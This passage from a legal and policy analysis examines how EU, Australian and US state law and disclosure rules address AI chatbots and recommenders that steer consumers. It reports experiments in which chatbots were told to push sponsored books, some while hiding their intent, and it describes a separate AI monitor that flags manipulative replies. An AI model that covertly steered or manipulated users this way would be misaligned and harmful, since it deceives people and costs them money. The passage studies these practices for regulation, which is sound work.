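| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable | Arguable, even if learned | Yes, if it hides the firm's interest |
| Distorted behaviour | Yes, if people buy who otherwise wouldn't | Yes, if offers after near misses change what people bet | Yes, if savers switch funds |
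| Impaired decision | Doubtful if it states the odds | Arguable | Probably |
| Significant harm | Almost certainly not | Possibly, for heavy bettors | Depends on the amount and the fees |
| Listed vulnerability, for Article 5(1)(b) | No | Only if it exploits, say, heavy debt | Only if it exploits, say, old age |

The warranty chatbot does not meet the harm requirement in Article 5(1)(a). Thirteen dollars is not significant to most people, and paying it doesn't lead to anything worse. A regulator could add up the 60,000 overpayments because the article covers harm to a "group of persons", but that argument is weaker here than it was in *Orkin*. The preamble refers to sufficiently important effects on people's financial interests, and it would be strange to describe 60,000 trivial losses that way.

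Whether the betting app causes significant harm depends on the bettor. The extra $167 a year that parlays cost someone who stakes $20 a week is probably not significant. At $500 a week, the extra loss is about $4,200 a year, which is clearly serious for someone in debt. If the recommender has learned that people in debt chase their losses, Article 5(1)(b) may also apply to those customers. The regulator would still have to show that the app's offers caused the extra losses, since some bettors would have chosen parlays anyway.

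The harm from the investment assistant is hard to identify. A saver who moves $50,000 into the riskier fund could lose $12,500 in a bad year, but could gain as much in a good one. The regulator would do better to look at fees. If the riskier fund charges one percentage point more, it costs the saver about $500 a year whatever the market does, or about $10,000 over 20 years even if the investment never grows. EU investment law also requires firms to act in their clients' best interests, which is easier to apply here than the AI Act because no one has to prove significant harm.

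### Is the ban too narrow?

The main criticism is that few commercial systems meet every condition. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the AI Act as narrow by design and notes that chatbots and customer service assistants generally face minimal obligations. The harm condition also works badly for a system that takes a small amount from each of many people. A company that overcharged a million customers by $13 each would collect $13 million, far more than a fraudster who took $20,000 from one pensioner, yet only the fraudster would clearly have caused significant harm.

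A similar objection applies to the closed list. Lawmakers chose characteristics they could name in advance, but a learning system finds users' weaknesses from data. A person who bets recklessly for ten minutes after a near miss is vulnerable in a way the operator can exploit, and that vulnerability has nothing to do with age, disability or income.

The argument for the harm condition is that a ban with fines of up to 7% of turnover should be narrow. Without that condition, a regulator might have to decide whether an online shop manipulated someone into buying a more expensive kettle. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising that complies with other laws is not in itself harmful manipulation. The guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions but is open about its aims, gives people accurate and relevant information, and leaves them able to judge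 it.

Defenders can also point to the Directive, which the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as "a general safety net". An authority that can't prove significant harm under the AI Act can still bring a case under the Directive, where a distorted decision is enough. That is a good answer for the warranty chatbot. But it is convincing in general only if authorities use the Directive against practices that exploit biases, and it was only in 2024 that *Compass Banca* confirmed they could.

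The 2026 amendments to the AI Act appear to leave the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged. The European Parliament approved the amendments, which simplify compliance, in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* lists delays to some duties, simpler obligations for smaller organisations, and wider restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect on December 2 (EUbusiness, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps comes into force*, 2026).

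### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the 2022 Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule targets dark patterns, which are screen designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. It does not require that users be harmed.

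Article 25 protects consumers much less than its wording suggests. It applies only to online platforms, which are services that store and publish content for their users, such as social networks and marketplaces with outside sellers. It does not cover a shop that sells its own appliances, a betting app that offers only its own bets, or an assistant that gives private investment advice. It also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Even if the warranty chatbot ran on a large marketplace, a regulator would normally have to judge its sales pitch under the Directive.

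The Act's rules on recommender systems would be more useful if they applied to the betting app. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main factors that determine what users see, and any options users have to change them. Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests or behaviour. These services must also assess and reduce serious risks from their recommenders, including risks to consumer protection.

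If these rules applied to a sportsbook, it would have to disclose that its recommender ranks bets by expected revenue. Bettors could also switch to a version that ignored their past behaviour, which would stop offers timed to follow their near misses. But they would have to find the setting first, and someone about to chase a loss is unlikely to look for it.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

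On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices would carry over. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the Commission could investigate some cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

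The proposal's Article 10 takes most of its wording from the Digital Services Act but covers every trader with an online interface. It would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The shop and the sportsbook would both have to comply, and a regulator would not need to prove significant harm. The regulator would still have to show that the betting app's timing amounts to manipulation, a term with competing definitions.

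The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban some designs whatever their effect. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 banned practices, ten of them dark patterns. These dark patterns include giving an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one, much as Amazon allegedly did with its orange button. The DSA Observatory (2026) had argued in May for a blacklist of manipulative designs. A blacklist gives traders certainty, but a chatbot that describes a real flood uses none of these three designs. The Commission could add more dark patterns to the list without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome that power and think it should extend to the whole list, including offline practices.

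The proposal would also widen the definition of vulnerability beyond disability, age and credulity to include any specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues approve, because circumstances can make a person vulnerable in ways that no fixed category covers. The change would help someone whom a betting app targets after a divorce or redundancy. It would help less with near misses, which are common and individually not very serious.

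The proposal is more cautious about personalisation. Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling only if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A shop could therefore keep quoting higher prices for cover to the customers who most overestimate the risk, unless another rule stopped it. Traders would not have to collect extra data to identify vulnerable customers, which protects privacy but also gives traders a reason not to identify them. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The proposal's article on personalised advertising omits that ban, which would have fitted the case of the betting app well.

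The newest rules concern AI agents that can buy things for people. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that consumers could choose to confirm all, some or none of an agent's purchases. Whatever they chose, the agent would have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, or any conflict of interest the provider has, and ask for confirmation. These rules would cover a retailer's shopping assistant if it can conclude contracts. They exclude financial services, so they would not cover the investment assistant, which has the clearest conflict of interest of the three. Confirmation also protects only weakly against a bias, because a customer who is worried about a flood will readily confirm.

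Industry opposed the plan before the Commission published it. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms. Their argument is reasonable for outright deception but weaker for manipulative design, because Article 25 of the Digital Services Act doesn't cover most shops and the Directive requires a court to work from general principles each time. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, collect reactions from researchers, including the law professor Christoph Busch, who thinks the proposal closes gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

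Campaigners have the opposite complaint. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much to users. For example, the draft would require traders to let people switch off addictive features. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. The amount prevented would depend partly on how many people change their settings, and those who most need to may be the least likely to do so.

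None of this is law yet, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. That text would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which the whole Act would bind traders by 2030.

### Australia's planned ban

Australian law already prohibits misleading conduct and unconscionable conduct (behaviour so harsh that it offends conscience). A seller who is truthful and merely opportunistic may breach neither prohibition. The federal government therefore plans a general ban on unfair trading, with specific rules against practices such as subscription traps. *Subscription traps and hidden fees will be banned in Australia* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the bans on subscription traps and hidden fees will start on July 1, 2027, and that the government was also consulting on protection for small businesses.

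The Australian Treasury published a proposed test for the general ban in a consultation paper in November 2024. Conduct would be unfair if it:

- unreasonably distorts or manipulates a consumer's economic decisions or behaviour, or is likely to;
- causes the consumer material detriment, financial or otherwise, or is likely to.

The test closely resembles the Directive's general clause, but it replaces professional diligence with "unreasonably", so a court would not have to work out what honest traders in the industry usually do. It also requires detriment, whereas under the Directive a distorted decision is enough. Unlike the American unfairness test, it has no separate condition that consumers could not have avoided the harm, although a court might consider whether they could have when deciding what is unreasonable.

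The betting app would be in more difficulty under that wording than under the AI Act. Offering parlays just after a near miss looks like an attempt to influence a bettor's decision at a weak moment, and "material" is probably a lower bar than "significant". The $13 overpayment is a closer call. A court might call it immaterial if it considered only one customer, but might decide otherwise if it took the chatbot's 60,000 other customers into account. The outcome for the investment assistant would depend on a further choice by Parliament, because Australia regulates misleading and unconscionable conduct in financial services under a separate Act.

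## What disclosure can and cannot correct

A disclosure remedy is a rule that addresses a harm by requiring information, such as a label, warning or statement of odds. Lawmakers like disclosure because it leaves customers free to choose. For companies, it is often the cheapest way to comply with consumer law, and a clear notice can defeat a claim of deception. A company with a chatbot might have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, that someone has paid for the recommendation, or what the product's true odds and costs are. Information about odds and costs is the most useful for correcting a mistake about risk, but the new chatbot laws mostly require companies to disclose that customers are talking to a machine.

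### From a notice to a better choice

A disclosure improves a decision only if the customer notices it, understands it, connects it to the choice and adjusts by the right amount. If 70% of the customers who reach each step complete it, 24% complete all four.

| Step | The speaker is a machine | The recommendation is paid for | The true odds or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | See the notice before taking the advice | See which option the payment concerns | See the figure before deciding |
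| Understand | Know that no person is writing the replies | Know that payment can affect what the system says and leaves out | Know what a 1% risk means |
| Connect | Work out why this matters for a warranty or a fund | Treat praise for the option, and criticism of its rivals, as sales talk | Compare the average payout with the price |
| Adjust | No clear amount | Discount the advice by an unknown amount | Subtract $5 from $18 |

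The disclosures differ most in whether they help people work out the size of an error. A customer who learns that the warranty chatbot is software still doesn't know whether $18 is too much for the cover. A saver who learns that the investment firm earns more from one fund knows which way the advice is likely to be biased, but not by how much. Only the customer who learns that the cover pays out $5 on average can work out the size of the overpayment.

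### Labels that identify a machine

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people find a message less persuasive when they are told that AI wrote it. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

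The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Most participants believed the label they saw, but support rose by 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. This is good evidence that the label had little effect, because even a 1.7-point reduction would be less than a fifth of the messages' average effect.

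Some earlier studies found that AI labels do affect people's judgments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. In another, participants considered an adviser less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. One explanation is that these studies measured different things. People may rate a message lower because a machine wrote it and still change their minds after reading it.

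The result may not apply to every sales chatbot. Gallegos and colleagues called the AI an "expert", which may have made the label more flattering than a plain notice. They also had the model write evidence-based arguments, and suggest that people might be more suspicious of an AI that tells personal stories. The warranty chatbot's stories about flooded kitchens are closer to that style. But even if disclosure leads a customer to discount those stories, it doesn't tell them how often kitchens flood.

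### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran the most relevant test of a payment label. Their 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles that cost $7.40 on average. A computer randomly designated as sponsored a fifth of the books that participants saw, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others.

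There were five conditions, with about 400 people in each:

- a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of the results;
- a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally;
- a chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books;
- the same persuading chatbot, with an advance warning that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of them;
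- a persuading chatbot with further instructions to hide what it was doing.

The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

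| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
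| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Those who noticed bias in the persuading chatbot averaged 80%.

Replacing search with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change what people chose. The share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models. This fits the earlier experiments, in which a hidden goal had a larger effect than a list of manipulative tactics.

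The share was 55.5% with the warning and labels, compared with 61.2% without them. The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that labels have no effect. The 95% interval, adjusted for the study's ten comparisons between conditions, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about ten points, and would have needed roughly 1,170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.7 points. The comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February.

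In the experiment, people who saw the warning and labels still chose sponsored books 28.6 points more often than people who used the neutral chatbot (interval 19.5 to 37.8). A rule that prevented a 5.7-point shift might be worth having, since a label costs almost nothing, but most of the chatbot's influence would remain.

Part of the reason may be that the label marked only the sponsored books, while the chatbots also talked down the others. The persuading chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation. They also added caveats and warnings to other books far more often, and described them in flat, brief terms. These two ways of talking down the alternatives were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this correlation may not be causal. But a "Sponsored" label on one book gives a reader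 no reason to doubt a lukewarm description of another. Sometimes the chatbots presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, which a printed label can't do.

The second choice between the book and the dollar suggests the label omitted something that mattered to people's decisions. In the labelled group, 23 of the 155 people who had kept their book gave it up after the researchers' explanation, and three switched the other way. The share keeping a book fell by a net 5 percentage points, about the same as in the groups that had seen no labels, although the labelled group already knew which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues think people noticed the label but did not treat the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. Some may also have changed their minds because the explanation made them feel they should.

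Most people who had kept their book still kept it. Because sponsorship was random, the typical participant lost nothing by choosing a sponsored title. The experiment shows that a label does little to stop steering, but it doesn't show that the steering was harmful. People might pay more attention to a label when choosing a $50,000 investment than when choosing a novel.

The results also suggest that a disclosure rule might cost a company very little. The openly labelled chatbot got 55.5% of people to choose a sponsored book, while the one that hid its intent got 40.7%. A company that cared only about sponsored sales would do better to label the sponsorship and push hard than to hide it and push gently.

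### When advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the person they advised gave a higher estimate, and some of those people knew this.

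Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed exaggerated more than those whose conflict was kept secret. Their listeners discounted the advice, but by too little, and made worse estimates than listeners who didn't know about the conflict. Suppose a jar contains $16. An adviser with a secret conflict says $20, and the listener guesses $18. When the conflict is disclosed, the adviser says $24, and the listener subtracts $4 and guesses $20. This listener noticed the disclosure, understood it and connected it to the advice, but still didn't subtract enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

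Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they feel entitled to once they have given a warning, or because they expect clients to discount their advice. A chatbot has no conscience, and in the book experiment the models used much the same tactics with labels as without. But the people who write a chatbot's instructions could respond as the human advisers did. If labels reduced sales of the riskier fund, the investment firm could tell its assistant to praise the fund more strongly, or the assistant could learn to do so from revenue data.

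Disclosure does not always make advisers behave worse. In later experiments, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Disclosing payments might therefore help more by embarrassing the investment firm into taking equal payment for both funds than by leading savers to discount its advice. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, disclosing a financial interest made no significant difference to investors' choices, which gives little reason to rely on savers to make that adjustment.

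### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure is one of the most common forms of regulation and one of the least successful. For it to work, lawmakers must identify the right information, companies must present it properly, and customers must read it, understand it and use it well. Any of them can fail, and customers usually have good reasons not to read.

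One reason disclosure can fail is volume. A single disclosure may contain more than anyone can absorb, and even a short one competes for attention with all the others a person sees that day. A lawmaker who adds a notice sees only its benefit, because nobody is responsible for the attention it takes from other notices. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think that most people dislike making complicated decisions and would rather have advice than data. Lawmakers keep choosing disclosure anyway because it costs the government little and hardly anyone opposes it, and a disclosure law can take the place of something more effective.

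Defenders of disclosure reply that a notice can help people who never read it. Journalists, rival companies and regulators may read it, and the company may improve its product to avoid publishing an embarrassing figure. That is a strong argument for making the investment firm report what each fund pays it, since even a few readers could expose the steering. The argument is weaker for a notice inside a private conversation, which only one customer sees.

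The critique is also more convincing about long documents than about single facts. The warranty customer can learn that the warranty pays back $5 on average without reading a contract. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simplification can make disclosure work in general, because many decisions are complicated and a short summary leaves out things that matter to somebody. That is true of a mortgage, but someone buying an appliance warranty needs to know little more than its price, the risk of a breakdown and the repair cost.

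### Odds and costs that people can use

The evidence is better for telling people the odds in a format that suits the error. Base-rate neglect is the clearest example. For the rare disease described earlier, a doctor could use counts instead of percentages and say that of every 1,000 people tested, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 are healthy but also test positive. A patient can then see that only about one in 51 people with a positive result is ill.

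In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that people solved 16% of Bayesian reasoning problems correctly when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as counts of cases. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found a smaller improvement, from about 4% to 24%. Changing the wording helps a lot, but most people still get the wrong answer.

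Stating a risk as a count can worsen the error of someone who already gives a small risk too much weight. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. The clinicians refused 41% of the time when they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, and 21% of the time when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The count probably made the violent patients easier to picture. A warranty chatbot could exploit this by telling a customer that one in every 100 buyers comes home to a flooded kitchen.

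Stating costs in money avoids some of this problem, because the customer doesn't have to judge how bad a probability is. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) tested several disclosures on real customers taking out payday loans, which are short, expensive loans that borrowers often renew. Customers who saw how the fees would add up in dollars over several months borrowed about 11% less often over the next four months. Most carried on borrowing, though for some that may have been the best choice available.

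The wording of a cost also affects how gamblers perceive it. *Equivalent gambling warning labels are perceived differently* (Newall, Walasek and Ludvig, 2020) compared labels stating how much of the money staked a game returns to players with labels stating how much it keeps. A game that returns 90% keeps 10%, so the labels are equivalent. Gamblers who saw how much the game keeps thought they were less likely to win and understood the label better.

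For warranties, the most direct evidence is still Abito and Salant's finding that people who learned the failure rate were willing to pay about half as much for cover. A good disclosure would also include the average payout, because their experiments show that customers need different figures. The failure rate helps a customer who guesses that 14% of televisions break, but one who knows that the risk is 1% and still acts as if it were 4% needs the average payout.

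| Offer | What the customer sees now | The same offer in counts and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Appliance cover | "Protect yourself from a $500 repair for only $18." | "Of every 100 customers who buy this cover, about 1 makes a claim. Together they pay $1,800 and get back $500. On average, you pay $18 and get back $5." |
| Five-leg parlay | "Turn $1 into $25.42!" | "Of every 32 bets like this, about 1 wins, 5 miss by a single result and 26 miss by more. On average, we keep 21 cents of each dollar you bet. On a single bet, we keep 4.5 cents." |

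The parlay notice tells bettors that near misses are common, which is useful because the recommender makes its offer just after one. The notice could add that a near miss doesn't improve the odds of the next bet. A bettor would also see that moving from a $20 single bet to a $20 parlay raises the average loss from 90 cents to $4.11. Someone who wants the excitement of a long shot can still place the bet.

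These rewritten offers assume that the company knows the odds. The shop can calculate them from its repair records. A sportsbook has no exact probability for a football match, but it could publish the share of the money bet on earlier five-leg parlays that it kept. The investment firm cannot know how either fund will perform, but it can state how often each has fallen and what each fund's fees would be in dollars. Seeing total costs might also have helped the investors in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, where comparing management fees alone could lead them to the worse fund.

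A seller can disclose the required figures and still reduce their effect. The warranty chatbot, for example, could give the average payout and then spend five minutes on the one customer whose ceiling collapsed. Requiring the figure before the pitch and again beside the purchase button would make this harder. No experiment described here tests whether a plain cost figure still influences buyers after a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and a regulator would want that evidence most.

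### Warnings during the conversation

If people want advice more than data, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider think, a second AI system could advise them about the one they are using. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when it detects a manipulative message. The dog runs on a separate open model that checks each reply for five patterns, including flattery, favouring a brand, and slipping in topics the user never raised.

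In the experiment, 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a presentation. The researchers had told the chatbot to use a manipulative pattern in ten of its 28 replies. A control group of 30 had no help. Two groups of 30 read a briefing about the patterns beforehand, and one of these groups also had to write an example. For the other two groups, the dog barked during the conversation and asked a question about the suspicious message. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

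The control group followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time. The rate was 53.7% with dismissable warnings, the only significant reduction. It was 63.0% for people who had to type a reply and about 60% for both groups that received a briefing. In one decision, the chatbot warmly described a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than one nearby. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable warnings.

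That is a bigger improvement than the label produced in the book experiment, and the hotel choice involved a visibly worse option. But the two experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results are not directly comparable. The difference between the dismissable warning and the compulsory reply was not significant, and each group had only 30 people, so it is too early to conclude that dismissable warnings work better.

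The warnings seem to have worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% of them flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the dismissable warnings did not significantly change this. Perhaps a warning makes people pause and check the hotel's rating without deciding that anyone has manipulated them. If so, regulators who test a warning by asking people what they noticed could reject one that works.

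False alarms are a practical problem. In the group with dismissable warnings, the dog barked about 13 times per person, and about four of those barks came at replies that the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative. The study's main measure covers only manipulative suggestions, so it doesn't show whether false alarms put people off good ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite research showing that people learn to ignore computer security warnings they see repeatedly, so an effect measured in one session of about half an hour may fade over months of use.

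The monitor would help with the three cases to different degrees. It might catch the investment assistant describing one fund in glowing detail and the other in a sentence, which resembles the hotel example. It might miss the warranty chatbot, because none of its five categories covers a true, frightening story or a missing failure rate. It could not check the betting app's recommender, which sends no messages. A monitor with data on typical breakdown rates and parlay margins could supply the missing figure itself, so customers would not have to rely on the seller for it.

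### What chatbots must disclose now

The EU's disclosure duty has applied since August 2, 2026. *Article 50* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, says that companies should read the exception narrowly and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

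The duty covers only systems that hold a genuine two-way exchange with people, so it applies to the warranty chatbot and the investment assistant but not to the betting app's recommender. Article 50 also requires companies to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them, but not to explain its purpose. A shop that detected worry in a caller's voice could comply without revealing that it used the worry to time its offer of cover.

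The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation, fraud and "manipulation at scale" among the risks that Article 50 is meant to reduce. A notice is well suited to preventing impersonation, since a user who knows that a chatbot is a machine will not mistake it for a human adviser. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues gives less reason to expect a notice to weaken honest-sounding persuasion.

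Article 50 leaves other disclosure duties in place, and customers in the EU may learn about payments through those duties. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already requires traders to disclose clearly when someone has paid for a higher ranking in search results. A court would have to decide how far that rule covers a chatbot's recommendation. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would settle the question for shopping agents by requiring them to disclose such payments.

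California and New York have laws for companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. LexBlog reports that New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, requires an operator to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours it must remind the user of this and suggest a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

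The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users they are not communicating with a human, whether or not anyone would otherwise be misled. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, but they need not repeat the opening notice more than once a day. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but users cannot sue.

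| Law | The speaker is a machine | The recommendation is paid for | The true odds or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless it is obvious | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | Yes, if a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | No | No figures, only a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
| New York's companion law | Yes, at the start and every three hours | No | No |

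The two state laws were written to address a different problem from errors about risk, so it would be unfair to call them failures for not correcting those errors. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York lawmaker Alex Bores explains that people can know they are talking to an AI and still start to treat it as human. The reminder is meant to interrupt a growing emotional attachment. California's law also requires operators to have procedures for conversations about suicide.

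Neither state law is likely to cover the warranty chatbot. California excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service, and JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a similar exclusion in New York. An investment assistant that only discusses funds probably would not count as a companion either. The laws would apply to an app that a lonely user talks to every evening, even if it began to recommend a sportsbook. In New York, the app's operator would have to remind the user every three hours that the companion was not human, but the companion law would not require the operator to disclose that the sportsbook was paying for the recommendation, or that a five-leg parlay loses an average of 21 cents per dollar bet.

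## Proof, remedies beyond disclosure, and free-speech limits

A bettor who sues after seeing the notice and switching to costlier bets anyway has only a screenshot of a parlay offer and a losing ticket as evidence. The operator holds the rest of the evidence, including the recommender's training data and a log of what it showed every other customer. The outcome may depend more on which records the court orders the operator to produce than on which legal doctrine the bettor chooses.

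### What a claimant has to show

Legal tests differ, but most of them require some of these facts:

- steering: the system favoured an option that paid the company more;
- state of mind: the company intended this, knew about it or was careless about it;
- causation: customers chose differently as a result;
- loss: the different choice left them worse off.

Unfairness claims need no proof of state of mind, for example, but securities manipulation claims do. Several kinds of record can help.

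| Record | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The company told a chatbot to favour an option | A recommender trained on revenue may have none |
| Training objective | What the company rewarded the system for | Not which methods the system learned |
| Tests of alternative designs | The company knew of a fairer design and what it would cost | The company may never have run any |
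| Conversation and display logs | What each customer saw, and when | Not what the customer would otherwise have done |
| Comparison with a neutral version | How far the system changed choices and losses | The two sides will dispute what "neutral" means |

The investment assistant is the easiest case to prove because one line in its instructions, such as "lead with the growth fund's recent returns", could establish both steering and intent.

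The warranty chatbot's logs might contain hundreds of thousands of conversations, too many for anyone to read. Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative framing in shopping conversations with moderate accuracy. That is good enough for deciding which conversations to read but not for proving a case, because most flags can be wrong when manipulation is rare. For example, a detector might catch 80% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flag 20% of the others. If 5,000 of 100,000 conversations are manipulative, it flags 4,000 of those and 19,000 others, so only 17% of the flags are correct.

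### Proving the case against the betting app

Nobody at the betting company programmed the recommender to wait for a near miss. The training objective shows only that the company wanted revenue, which it would readily admit, so the claimant has to start with the display logs.

Suppose the app put a five-leg parlay at the top of the screen 40% of the time after a near miss, meaning a parlay lost by a single leg, and 15% of the time otherwise. The near miss may not explain the whole 25-point gap, because only people who bet on parlays can have one, and the app might sensibly show parlays to those people anyway. A fairer comparison uses the same customers after parlays that missed by two or more legs. If the app put the five-leg parlay at the top 25% of the time in those cases, the near miss itself accounts for at most 15 points of the gap.

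An expert could then replay the decisions by taking a customer's logged record, changing only the last result from one missed leg to three, and running the recommender again. If the parlay drops down the screen, the system was responding to the near miss, regardless of what anyone intended. The replay requires the version of the model that made the original offer, and a system that updates after every bet may have overwritten it. A rule requiring operators to keep old versions might help claimants more than a better definition of manipulation would.

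To prove causation, the claimant has to show what customers would have done without the tactic. The operator may already have this evidence from the offers its recommender occasionally makes to gather data. If it picks those offers at random, they amount to a small experiment. The operator could also run a larger one, giving 50,000 customers the existing recommender and another 50,000 a version that ignores recent results. Suppose that after three months the first group has moved $30 more per person from single bets to parlays than the second. Each dollar moved costs a customer about 16 cents on average, so the tactic cost the first group $4.82 per person, or about $241,000 in total.

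The operator would probably dispute the comparison and might prefer a baseline in which staff choose the offers, since staff may promote parlays too. The claimant might prefer an app with no promotions, which would make the loss look larger. If the complaint is about timing, the neutral version should differ only in timing. Even then, hiding the last result from the system may not be enough, because a long pause over a losing ticket could reveal the loss.

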